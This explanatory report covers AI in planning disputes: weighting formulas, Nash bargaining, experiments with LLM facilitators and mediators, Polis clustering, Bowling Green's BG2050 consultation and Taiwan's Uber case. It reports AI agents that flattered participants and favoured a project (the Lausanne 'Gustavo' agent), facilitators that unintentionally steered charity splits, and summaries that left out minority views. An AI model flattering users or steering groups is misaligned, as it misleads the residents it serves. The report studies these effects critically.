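The combined score rises from 2.07 to 2.22, closer to the 2.6 that residents agreed on in discussion. But across the study's 80 combinations of street and criterion, the method's final score was closer than the plain average to the residents' agreed score in 31 cases and further from it in 42.

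A more serious problem is that the formula gives more weight to ratings further from the average, whatever the reason for the difference. On Vivian Avenue, it reduced the weight given to disabled participants because their rating happened to be close to the average. In Minneapolis, where most comments were supportive or neutral, it could have given extra weight to homeowners who wanted no apartment buildings near them.

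The formula also rewards exaggeration. If the LGBTQ participants had rated Vivian Avenue 4 instead of 3, the plain average would have risen by 0.17, but the score after one update would have risen by 0.35.

Extra weight may also do too little for someone who cannot use a street at all. On the third street in the earlier table, the disabled participants' weight roughly doubled to 0.32, but the practicality score fell only from 3.2 to 2.9, still close to "adequately functional". A minimum standard for wheelchair access would protect wheelchair users better.

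The method records every change in the weights, so a group can see where others overrode its view. Mushkani and colleagues also suggest that LLM agents could represent the groups and exchange proposals, but they have not tested this.

### How a neutral formula passes on existing power

The prototype uses a simplified rule, but Mushkani and colleagues suggest that a full version could use a formal one, such as the Nash bargaining solution (1950). The Nash solution chooses the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. If two parties would receive *x* and *y* from a deal, and *a* and *b* without one, the rule maximises (*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*).

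Suppose two parties have 100 to divide. In the first case, neither gets anything without a deal. In the second case, one party can get 40 on its own.

| Split | Product with fallbacks of 0 and 0 | Product with fallbacks of 0 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 20 × 40 = 800 |
| 30 and 70 | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | **30 × 30 = 900** |
| 40 and 60 | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 40 × 20 = 800 |
| 50 and 50 | **50 × 50 = 2,500** | 50 × 10 = 500 |

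The rule gives 50 and 50 in the first case, and 30 and 70 in the second. In the second case, the second party gets 40 even without a deal, so only the remaining 60 depends on a deal, and the rule divides that equally.

The formula treats both parties alike, so a tester who swapped their names and fallbacks would find the shares swapped too and detect no bias. Yet one party gets more than twice as much as the other because of an advantage it had before the talks began. The result is the same whether that advantage came from hard work, inherited land or an alderman's favour. Mushkani and colleagues recognise that Nash bargaining assumes the parties bargain on equal terms, which their participants do not.

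Fallbacks matter in practice because the second party would walk away from any offer below 40. The rule can also help a weaker party that is about to accept too little. In the earlier dispute over rented flats, where each household's fallback was £5,000 and the developer's limit was £20,000, the Nash solution is £12,500, well above the £7,000 that the tenants nearly accepted. If the legal minimum rose to £10,000 and the developer's limit stayed the same, the solution would be £15,000.

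A designer can offset unequal power by giving the parties different weights, which in this formula are exponents on their gains. Changing the split from 30 and 70 back to 50 and 50 requires giving the weaker party five times the stronger party's weight, so that it receives 50 of the 60 they gain by agreeing. But if the stronger party could get 60 alone, no weights would produce an equal split, because it would refuse 50. Weights can redistribute only what the parties gain from a deal. Redistributing more than that requires changing the fallbacks, usually through law or money.

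### Who may set the weights

Mathematics cannot show that five to one is the right ratio. Someone with the authority to decide has to judge whether equal shares are fair in this dispute.

A company that builds an AI mediator can choose the mediator's starting weights, but the people affected did not elect the company and usually cannot dismiss it. Human mediators also lack public authority, as Stulberg pointed out in his objection to Susskind. The parties could agree on the weights themselves, much as members of the Sacramento Water Forum agreed on voting rules. But a strong party will accept only weights that leave it better off than no deal would.

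In his thesis, Mushkani proposes giving residents power over an AI system's goals, limits and acceptable risks, while experts work within those bounds. Organised interests could take over a residents' body, so he suggests recruiting from underrepresented groups, rotating and paying members, and using independent facilitators. These measures would make the body more representative, but a council or legislature would still have to give it legal authority.

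An elected council has the clearest claim to set the weights, because voters can remove it and courts can review its decisions. But it may be a party to the dispute, and it answers mainly to the majority. Some protections should therefore be written into law so that no weighting can override them, and wheelchair access is an obvious candidate. For everything else, the council could publish its weights and reasons before it sees anyone's ratings, and allow appeals. The AI system could then show the result with and without the weights, so that everyone could see who gained and who lost.

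Even then, people would disagree about who deserves extra weight. The Minneapolis planners made a special effort to hear tenants, people of colour and residents on low incomes, because these groups had seldom taken part before. One opponent complained that the city treated the discomfort of white, middle-class homeowners as "of no consequence". If the city had published its weights, that opponent could have challenged them specifically, but would probably still have disagreed with them.

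## AI facilitators in live groups: what the experiments measured

The Habermas Machine and the Montreal prototype both work on opinions that people give separately. An AI facilitator joins the discussion, reads each message as it arrives and decides whether to add one of its own. It may seem neutral because it only helps people talk, but each of its usual contributions can also change the result. On the shopping street, this might happen as follows:

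| What the facilitator does | How it could help | How it could steer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a quiet member | a disabled resident mentions the pharmacy door | it prompts only people who favour one design |
| Asks for facts that nobody has shared | a shopkeeper says when his deliveries come | it asks only one side for evidence |
| Summarises | everyone sees what is still in dispute | it repeats one proposal and drops another |
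| Argues against an early agreement | the group notices a problem it had missed | it chooses which rejected design gets a second hearing |
| Suggests a compromise | the parties consider a loading bay until ten | its first figure becomes the one they bargain over |

How much a facilitator helps probably depends on whether the group disagrees over facts, values or interests. A factual question, such as whether a delivery van can turn at a junction, has a right answer, and the group may only need to hear from the person who knows it. Whether a street should be lively or quiet depends on people's values. Removing a row of parking sets people's interests against each other, and those who used it lose it however good the discussion was. Planners often face conflicting interests, but researchers have mostly tested disagreements over facts and values.

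### Tasks with a right answer

Psychologists use the "hidden profile" task to study how groups pool what they know. Each member gets only some of the facts about several options, and the best option looks worse than it is until members combine their facts. Groups often fail to choose it because they keep discussing facts that everyone already has.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 281 groups of five decision-makers, who had to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2 when each good fact counted as one point and each bad fact as minus one, but every member's own facts made Myloria look best. Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either an untrained person or GPT-4o, who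 was told to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator shared more facts, mainly because their least active members took part more. However, neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly improved the final choice.

A later experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to pick the best of three candidates for a university job. For each candidate, each member saw four ratings that the whole group saw and two that only that member saw. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

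The facilitator consisted of two copies of GPT-5. It could respond with a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument against an agreement that was forming too fast. Whenever someone posted a message, the first copy scored how much each response would help, from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, the second copy wrote that response. The facilitator was not given the ratings, so it could not tell the group the answer.

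| | No facilitator | AI messages each member privately | AI messages the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Privately held facts shared about the right candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The odds of a correct choice were 2.69 times as high with either form of AI facilitation. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true improvement could be slight or very large.

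A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the AI facilitator made unanimous votes of any kind more likely. Part of the gain could therefore come from persuading one dissenter to join two members who were already right. The results for the private version fit this explanation, because its groups did as well as the others without sharing significantly more private facts than groups with no facilitator. In a planning dispute, persuading the dissenter to agree would be a failure if, for example, she were the only person who needed a bay at the pharmacy door.

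Córdova and colleagues think their facilitator did better than GPT-4o because it intervened when the group needed help and targeted three known causes of failure. Their task may also have been easier, because their participants began with different favourites, whereas everyone in the earlier experiment initially leaned towards the same wrong city. Aalborg's residents were more like the participants in the earlier experiment, since they had all read in the same newspaper that trade depended on motorists. Asking everyone in such a town to speak may only lead them to repeat the same mistake.

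Participants preferred the facilitator that addressed the whole group, and some disliked that the private facilitator sent each member different messages. Human mediators often do this in caucuses, but the parties know about it and can ask the mediator what she is doing.

### Tasks where values differ

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. In each of three rounds, members individually split a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then individually split it again. The more closely a group's members agreed, the more their split counted towards the payout.

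The larger of two studies had 675 people in 225 groups. Every group tried three conditions in random order: no facilitator, an AI facilitator that summarised, and one that watched for problems such as hasty agreement and responded with questions and prompts.

| Average per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
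| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in the number of messages per person | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed closely without one. When participants compared the three rounds, they clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But members did not contribute more equally or report feeling more heard. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion". Participants may have valued something that counts of contributions do not measure, such as having someone acknowledge their point, but their ratings straight after each round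 do not show it either.

The facilitators changed where some of the money went, though nobody had told them to favour or oppose any charity. Transcripts suggest that they often restated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and that the groups then used these as reference points. In a street budget of £1 million, a shift of 5.5 percentage points would move £55,000.

The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory, so the exact figures need replication before anyone relies on them. The analysis also cannot show that the facilitated groups chose badly, because no split was correct. Steering is therefore harder to recognise when values differ than when a task has a right answer. A council could check for it the same way, by giving the same question to some groups without AI and comparing the support for each option. Comparing only how far the groups agreed would have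 missed the shift in the charity study.

The smaller study suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to choosing a facilitator. It tested three AI models with the same short instructions on 204 people. Participants preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to Claude 4.5 Haiku, but wrote slightly more messages when Haiku was facilitating. The two preferred models each wrote more than twice as many words as Haiku. Developers often train models on users' preferences, which could reward a facilitator that talks too much.

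#### Preparing people before they meet

AI can also prepare people separately and then leave the discussion to them. Bergen and Kraus prepared students for a dispute between flatmates, but the students never went on to negotiate. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) did follow people into a discussion in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They put 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three, and each group discussed one of three policies: police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting.

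Before the discussion, each person spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew rather than assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Some answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. An LLM then scored the discussions using the Discourse Quality Index.

Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) or written alone (*d* = 0.27), where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Both effects are fairly small. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with an expected 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The gain over the video was larger in groups with both supporters and opponents (*d* = 0.38), and groups whose members started on the same side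 showed no gain. This is encouraging because planners would mostly deal with divided groups.

Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. Councils that ask residents to send in comments before a meeting may be making those residents' views slightly more extreme.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot steered people's opinions. Before the discussion, 13.8% of chatbot users had switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 6.4% of those who had watched the video. By the end, opinions in all three conditions had shifted by about the same amount and in the same direction. The chatbot seems to have led people to change their minds earlier, in ways that discussion would have produced anyway, at least on these three policies.

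The quality scores are less certain, because Google's Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the main judge. Participants may have picked up ways of arguing that this model rates highly. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and with human checks of 108 messages, and found good agreement. They did not ask the groups to decide anything, so the experiment did not test whether better arguments lead to better decisions.

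#### Automated moderation at Stanford

Software can also run a discussion without adding opinions or summaries. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform that manages the speaking queue and agenda for groups of about 8 to 15 people. It privately encourages quiet participants to speak and can suggest an argument that the group has hardly discussed. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025.

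A Finnish trial randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on a video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform, where software managed turns instead. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This is good evidence that software can manage turns about as well as a person when people only exchange views. The Stanford format does not ask participants to agree, so the trial does not show whether the software could help opponents reach a deal. The software could also steer the group by suggesting a neglected argument, since an argument may be neglected because it is new or because most people think it is bad.

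#### A street redesign in Lausanne

*Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest in subject to the shopping street. The researchers adapted a real plan from Lausanne, Switzerland, which would add cycle lanes, trees and benches and remove parking. They asked 200 people, most of them in Britain, to imagine living in the city and vote on the plan. Half learned about it from narrated 360-degree videos and half from text and pictures.

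Everyone then chatted individually with two AI agents. Flo used a set of approved information to answer factual questions, and Gustavo asked open questions and encouraged people to consider others' points of view. Only the assignment to video or text was random, so the experiment cannot show how either agent affected people's opinions. People sent an average of 7.8 messages to Gustavo and 4.7 to Flo, but Gustavo had instructions to keep asking questions.

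The conversations with Flo revealed a gap in the city's information. The researchers had modelled their briefing on official documents, which gave neither the cost nor the construction time. Flo had both figures; 36% of participants asked about the cost and 15% about the time. A council could run a trial like this before a consultation, then add the information people ask for most.

Gustavo was less successful as a neutral partner. In their written feedback, eight people (4%) said that the agents, especially Gustavo, flattered them or agreed too readily. Others thought the AI favoured the project, and one called it a "salesperson". The researchers had asked whether the agents were helpful or exerted undue influence. These people brought up the flattery unprompted, so others may have noticed it without mentioning it, and people who enjoyed it had no reason to complain. Flattery could do harm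 in a real dispute. If an agent privately tells a shopkeeper and a cyclist that each has made an excellent point, both may arrive at the meeting less willing to compromise. Gustavo also failed to get four people who were firmly against the project to consider any other view.

At the end, 97% of the video group and 95% of the text group approved the plan. Online comments by Lausanne residents on the real project had been mostly hostile. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that the design of comment sections partly explains the difference. A simpler explanation is that none of the participants would lose a parking space, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

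### Tasks where one person's gain is another's loss

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediation in an angry dispute. A buyer wants a refund from an online shop that he says sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses, and each has posted a bad review of the other. In the experiment, 164 people played the seller, another 50 acted as mediators, and GPT-4o played the buyer. Each seller had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

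The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did, and it more often suggested trades, such as a refund in return for removing a review. It may also have helped the two sides get more in total when their priorities differed, but that result was only marginally significant. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about every issue. Joseph Stulberg argued that a mediator has to win the parties' trust to learn this, so the experiment did not test what he considered the hardest part of the job.

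In an experiment with 344 people, Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs negotiate the sale of a web domain. An LLM joined only after a pair had made a deal. It interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both sides accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time.

This looks useful for finding improvements the parties have missed. However, each party can now fall back on the first deal, so the revised deal preserves any advantage the stronger party has already gained. If the tenants in the earlier example had settled for £7,000, the LLM might have found them a better moving date, but the developer would have rejected any proposal that simply raised the payment.

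Groups bargained over money in only one of the experiments. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to form a team and divide a pool of real money. The rules gave members unequal bargaining power and made an even split impossible. The same groups also discussed a policy and tried to agree on a charity.

The researchers compared two AI facilitators. The first, used by 144 groups, followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. The second, used by 154 groups recruited later, followed 53 general rules that an AI system had written from the first groups' transcripts, ratings and results. In the negotiation, 84.6% of groups with the first facilitator reached a valid deal, compared with 76.8% with the second, a difference that may be due to chance. Across all three tasks, participants reported less friction with the second facilitator,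 which intervened about a quarter less often. Some participants had found the first facilitator pushy or said it followed up with only one or two people.

One learned rule was to ask questions instead of suggesting numbers that could anchor the group's decision. The rule might prevent the kind of steering seen in the charity study, but it would also stop a facilitator from proposing a specific compromise when the parties are stuck.

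No group negotiated without a facilitator, so the experiment cannot show whether either version helped. Success meant reaching a valid deal, regardless of how the money was divided. A facilitator that persuaded the weakest member to accept almost nothing would therefore have scored as well as one that got her a larger share. Lawrence Susskind raised the same objection to judging mediators by whether the parties sign an agreement.

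These ten studies, including the one with the flatmates, used twelve tasks. Two tasks had a right answer, six were about values, and four involved conflicting interests. Of those four, one was the flatmates' task, which involved no negotiation, and two were disputes between only two parties, so only one was a group negotiation. Nobody in any of the studies stood to lose a home, shop or parking space they already had.

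### What professional facilitators would not hand over

Most of these experiments compared AI with no facilitator or with untrained people. Those are often the realistic alternatives, since Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. A residents' committee that cannot afford that might reasonably use an AI facilitator that is no better than an amateur. But the comparisons leave out much of what professionals do.

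Beacock and Saltz (2025), in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, report interviews with 22 professional facilitators on six continents. The interviews were part of a project by Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, and several of the facilitators became co-authors, along with Alice Siu of Stanford University. Many welcomed AI for sorting large amounts of public input, and also wanted help with translation and with turning long briefing papers into audio, video or pictures.

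They were more cautious about live summaries and wanted participants to be able to correct any summary. They thought a private overview of the discussion would help the facilitator, but that showing it to participants could bias their reactions, steer the outcome or reinforce tensions. The interviews took place in early 2025, months before the charity study, where restating people's proposals seems to have had just this effect.

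The facilitators did not want AI to speed up the "hard work" of listening, questioning and compromising. They thought people accept a result partly because they have struggled towards it together, especially after a long conflict. Some facilitators stop groups from deciding too soon. The AI facilitator in the hiring experiment similarly argued against early agreement, so software can do at least part of this task. The facilitators worried more about perfect recall, because people often reach agreement by letting earlier objections drop, and an AI system that remembers everything could bring those objections back. This creates a dilemma for a mediator, because the shopkeeper may be glad if everyone forgets his angry first speech, while the disabled resident needs someone to remember the pharmacy door.

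Facilitators have a professional interest in concluding that AI should assist rather than replace them, and 22 people are a small sample. But Gelauff and colleagues, who designed the Stanford platform and have automated much of the moderator's job, also say they have not managed to replicate online the way people get to know one another over coffee and meals when they meet in person.

Above all, the facilitators said that most of their work happens before anyone meets, when they decide the purpose of the process and design it to fit. Before helping to set up the talks in Sacramento, Susan Sherry interviewed local leaders to find out who could block a deal. In the experiments, the researchers did this preparation themselves. They chose the participants, the nine charities, the five-minute limit and the reward for agreeing before the AI facilitator joined the charity discussions.

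## Bowling Green and Taiwan: AI that sorts the views of thousands

The AI facilitators in these experiments worked with groups of at most about 15 people. A county planning 25 years ahead may hear from thousands of people who will never join the same conversation. Polis, an open-source website, lets them vote on one another's statements and looks for statements that opposing groups both support. An LLM can then summarise the results. Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried this in 2025 for its long-range plan, ten years after Taiwan used Polis in a dispute over Uber.

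### How Polis finds agreement

Participants write statements about as long as a tweet and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to a statement, which prevents quarrels but also means that nobody has to answer an objection. Christopher Small and colleagues described the method in 2021. It has four steps:

1. The software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in the average vote.
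2. It reduces the table to a flat map. To do this, it finds the two combinations of statements on which people's votes differ most, and places each person by those two. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into two to five clusters.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each cluster that agrees, then multiplies the shares. The estimate is the number who agree plus one, divided by the number who voted plus two, so that a handful of votes can't produce a share of 0 or 1.

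Suppose eight residents vote on four statements about the shopping street:

| | Remove one row of parking | Customers must be able to park outside | Allow a loading bay until ten | Reserve the pharmacy space for disabled drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Ben | agree | disagree | agree | pass |
| Cara | agree | disagree | pass | disagree |
| Dev | agree | disagree | agree | disagree |
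| Eva | disagree | agree | agree | disagree |
| Finn | disagree | agree | agree | disagree |
| Gita | disagree | agree | disagree | pass |
| Hal | disagree | agree | agree | agree |
| **Score** | 0.14 | 0.14 | **0.44** | 0.06 |

The first four people form one cluster and the last four another. Three people in each cluster want the loading bay, so each share is 4/6 and the loading bay scores 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44. Everyone in one cluster and nobody in the other supports removing a row of parking, so that proposal scores only 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14.

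Multiplying the shares stops a large cluster from outvoting a small one. If all 80 people in one cluster support a statement and all 20 in the other oppose it, the statement has 80% support overall but scores about 0.04. A statement that 70% of each cluster supports scores 0.47.

Hal uses a wheelchair. He votes with the drivers on parking, so Polis puts him in their cluster, and his request for the pharmacy space gets the lowest score of the four. His votes are still in the table, but a planner couldn't see from the map or the list of shared statements that he has a separate problem. Polis protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a cluster of their own. Disabled residents probably won't form one, because they may disagree about everything except access.

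### Who took part in Bowling Green

Bowling Green is the main city of Warren County, which has about 150,000 people. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) projects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government as judge executive, began the planning in 2023 with a workshop for some 40 local leaders. About 100 volunteers later formed eight "pillar" groups on subjects such as housing and public health. According to PBS, Google's Jigsaw then approached Gorman with Sensemaker, its new AI tool for analysing large amounts of text. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* describes an earlier Polis consultation in the city, held in 2018 with about 2,000 people.

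The new consultation ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025 and asked what people wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years. The official results report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants, who cast 1,034,868 votes on 3,940 ideas.

Turnout equaled about 5% of the county's population, far more than a public hearing attracts. Supporters often describe it as a tenth of the population, but that figure compares participants from the whole county with the population of the city alone, which is about 75,000. Some participants may not have lived in the county, because the website was also open to people who only worked or spent time there.

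To reach people who don't usually take part, volunteers took tablets to soup kitchens, flea markets and the Islamic Center, and approached people queuing for driving licences. Darshana Narayanan, who has overseen the use of Polis for nearly a decade and helped in Bowling Green, describes this outreach in Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here’s What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice*.

Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, writes that the participants "closely mirrored the community". Nobody can confirm this, because the organisers stored no demographic data. The choice protected people's privacy and may have encouraged recent refugees to vote. But researchers needed the names and addresses in the minutes of Massachusetts housing hearings to show that speakers there were older and more settled than other voters. Without similar records, better software would not reveal whether Bowling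 Green's participants were skewed in the same way.

### What counted as agreement

Moderators decided which ideas people could vote on. Eight days before the end, Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that participants had submitted about 5,500 statements and that nearly 3,500 remained after moderation, which mainly removed repetition. This was sensible, since nobody wants to vote on the same request many times. But "more flats downtown" and "more flats downtown that nurses can afford" may look like repetition to a moderator and mean different things to a tenant.

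The average participant cast 131 votes and so judged about 3% of the ideas. Each idea received roughly 260 votes, which is enough to measure general support, but a group that made up 1% of participants would have cast only two or three of those votes.

The best-known result is that over half the ideas won agreement from at least 80% of the people who voted on them. It appears in Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, a case study written with help from AI. The percentage is taken over all of an idea's voters, unlike Polis's score across clusters, so an idea could reach 80% even if a whole cluster opposed it, as in the example with 80 and 20 people.

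People also agree more easily with an idea when nobody mentions its drawbacks. Participants broadly supported bike lanes and trails, but support became more mixed when a project needed a large tax increase or took space from cars. They wanted more affordable housing but disagreed about rent regulation and mandates. A council can use votes on separate ideas to decide where to begin, but it can't learn from them what people would give up. The votes also leave out many of the 83,000 people the county expects to add by 2050.

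Polis did show that people's views were not split into two neat camps. Narayanan compares votes on locally grown food, which most people liked, with votes on allowing drag shows in public spaces, which divided them. The most common position was to support both, and nearly as many people supported the food and opposed the shows. A person's view on one did not predict their view on the other. This is useful to a mediator because opponents on one question may be allies on the next.

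### What the summaries left out

Sensemaker, which ran on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and wrote a short summary of each topic. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that this saved 28 days of work. Lukensmeyer notes that the tool also identified a local wish for Bowling Green to have its own identity and not try to become another Nashville.

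The results report also shows how a summary can lose a subject. It gives the number of ideas in each subtopic, so a reader can compare these with the AI-written paragraph on equity and inclusion:

| Subtopic | Ideas | In the summary paragraph? |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural diversity | 32 | yes |
| Immigrant and refugee integration | 32 | yes |
| LGBTQ+ support | 21 | **no** |
| Racial equity | 21 | yes |
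| Accessibility | 18 | yes |
| Economic empowerment | 18 | yes |
| Representation in leadership | 8 | no |

The paragraph omits LGBTQ+ support, which had as many ideas as racial equity and more than two other subtopics the paragraph names. It was also among the subjects that divided participants most sharply. This one omission does not prove that Sensemaker avoided controversy. The county published the full data, so anyone could find the missing ideas, but an official who read only the highlights would not have known to look.

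Research suggests that such losses are systematic. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. People also reported whether they thought they held a minority opinion. Several LLMs summarised each set, and the researchers scored how well each summary represented each opinion. Minority opinions scored lower on average with every model.

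Some of this is unavoidable, since a short text about 1,000 opinions has to give more room to common ones. But the usual checks could miss it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which summaries could suppress minority views while keeping a similar overall meaning. It also criticises methods that have no explicit way to decide how far a minority view should influence the text. That decision is an aggregation rule, like the voting rule in the Habermas Machine, but here the model applies a rule that nobody has written down.

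LLMs may also lose evidence from personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that people had sent to US federal agencies with comments that LLMs wrote on the same proposals. About 60% of the claims in the LLMs' comments concerned procedure, compared with 16% in the human ones. Claims from personal experience almost disappeared from the LLMs' comments, at 0.8%. The study tested how LLMs write comments, not how they summarise them, and a summariser has people's stories to work from. Still, a model with the same tendency might turn a missed hospital appointment into "concerns about accessibility", and the engineer would no longer know which door was the problem.

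A council can reduce the risk fairly cheaply by having staff check whether the summary covers a random sample of comments, and by requiring a separate list of issues that few people raised but that would affect them severely. Participants can also check the summary. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that analyses small-group conversations while people are still in the room, so they can correct its account of what they meant. Bowling Green's report included a warning to verify its conclusions before using them for decisions.

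### Whether people want AI in the process

Distrust of AI can also keep people from joining a consultation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in February 2025, using quotas to match the German electorate by age, gender, region and education. Respondents read about a deliberation in which either humans or AI did tasks such as moderating, then rated how much they would like to take part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

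People were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse. The gap was smaller among those who saw benefits in AI for society and larger among those who worried about its risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation, based on attitudes to AI instead of education or income. In planning, this could create a bias that a demographic check would miss. For instance, using AI in a consultation on a data centre might put off residents who object to the project.

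The respondents were judging a description, and people who try such systems are often more positive. In the 2026 charity experiment, participants clearly preferred an AI facilitator to none. Google Cloud reports that 83% of Bowling Green residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. Apolitical describes the same 83% as participants, and if that is right, the survey left out anyone who didn't take part. None of these findings shows how people feel about AI after it has helped produce a decision that went against them.

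### What the county did with a million votes

No public body had promised to follow the results. Soon after the vote, the WKU Herald reported that more than 100 "listening partners", including the city manager and the university president, would receive the data and could each use it in their own way.

The pillar groups studied the results and wrote recommendations. InnoEngine, the local firm that ran the project, combined them under a steering committee of six: two people each from the county and the city, the head of the planning commission, and a representative of the chamber of commerce. Most of the volunteers came from businesses, public agencies and charities, and the plan lists three simply as local residents.

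The county's governing body, the Fiscal Court, received the strategic plan on 30 April 2026. WNKY's *Warren County eyes future growth* (2026) describes a discussion of the project at that meeting but no vote to adopt the plan. The plan gives no votes or agreement rates for its nine broad initiatives, so residents can't see which proposals came from the public and which from the volunteers.

Comparing the results report with the strategic plan gives a rough idea of which subjects carried over. The report highlighted seven that participants raised often, and the plan takes up several of them, including the riverfront, family attractions and grocery stores. The plan does not mention flooding or the traffic on Scottsville Road, even though roads and traffic drew 209 ideas, one of the largest totals for any subtopic. Nor does it mention LGBTQ residents, whom the summary paragraph had already left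 out. It does propose a bigger convention centre and a place on the Kentucky Bourbon Trail. The volunteers may have had good reasons for each choice, but they did not have to give them.

The missing subjects may return in the comprehensive plan, which matters more because Kentucky officials have to weigh rezoning requests against it. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that staff and InnoEngine re-sorted the votes to fit the plan's chapters and built an index of agreement and disagreement. Unlike the 80% figure, the index accounts for whether support is spread across clusters. The goals were still in draft that summer, with more meetings and surveys planned until the end of the year. The commission expects to finish the plan by the end of 2027.

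The clearest sign of influence so far concerns the riverfront. Apolitical reports that Gorman saw it emerge as a priority and that the county used this in asking for federal money. But riverfront parks were already in development, so the votes probably strengthened a project that officials wanted anyway. The votes may be more useful to the planners. Ben Peterson, who heads the planning commission, told Narayanan that hearing from the wider community gave his staff confidence in their conversations with officials and developers. Aalborg's Technical Department, which had surveys but few allies, would have welcomed being able to cite 8,000 people.

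### Taiwan and Uber

Taiwan's government went further than Warren County by presenting the results of a Polis vote to the companies it meant to regulate. After student protesters occupied the parliament in 2014, ministers invited g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, to design a new way to consult the public. The result was vTaiwan, which combined Polis with face-to-face meetings.

In 2015 it took up Uber, whose drivers carried passengers in private cars without the licences that taxi drivers needed. Voters soon split into two clusters, one for Uber and one against. People kept writing new statements in search of wider support, and by the end nearly everyone agreed that the government should use the occasion to make taxi firms improve their service. Officials then met Uber and the taxi industry, using the shared statements as the agenda, and anyone could watch the meeting online.

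The following year, the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that customers book by app. The cars do not have to be yellow, and passengers can see the driver's identity and the fare in advance. The new rules followed the shared statements fairly closely and gave ordinary taxi drivers a way to compete.

Uber did not comply at first. In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to NT$25 million, roughly US$800,000. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and came back two months later with cars from licensed rental firms. Taxi drivers protested this too, and in 2019 new rules pushed the company into working with licensed taxis. Polis helped shape the rules, but Uber accepted them only after fines had made refusing much more expensive.

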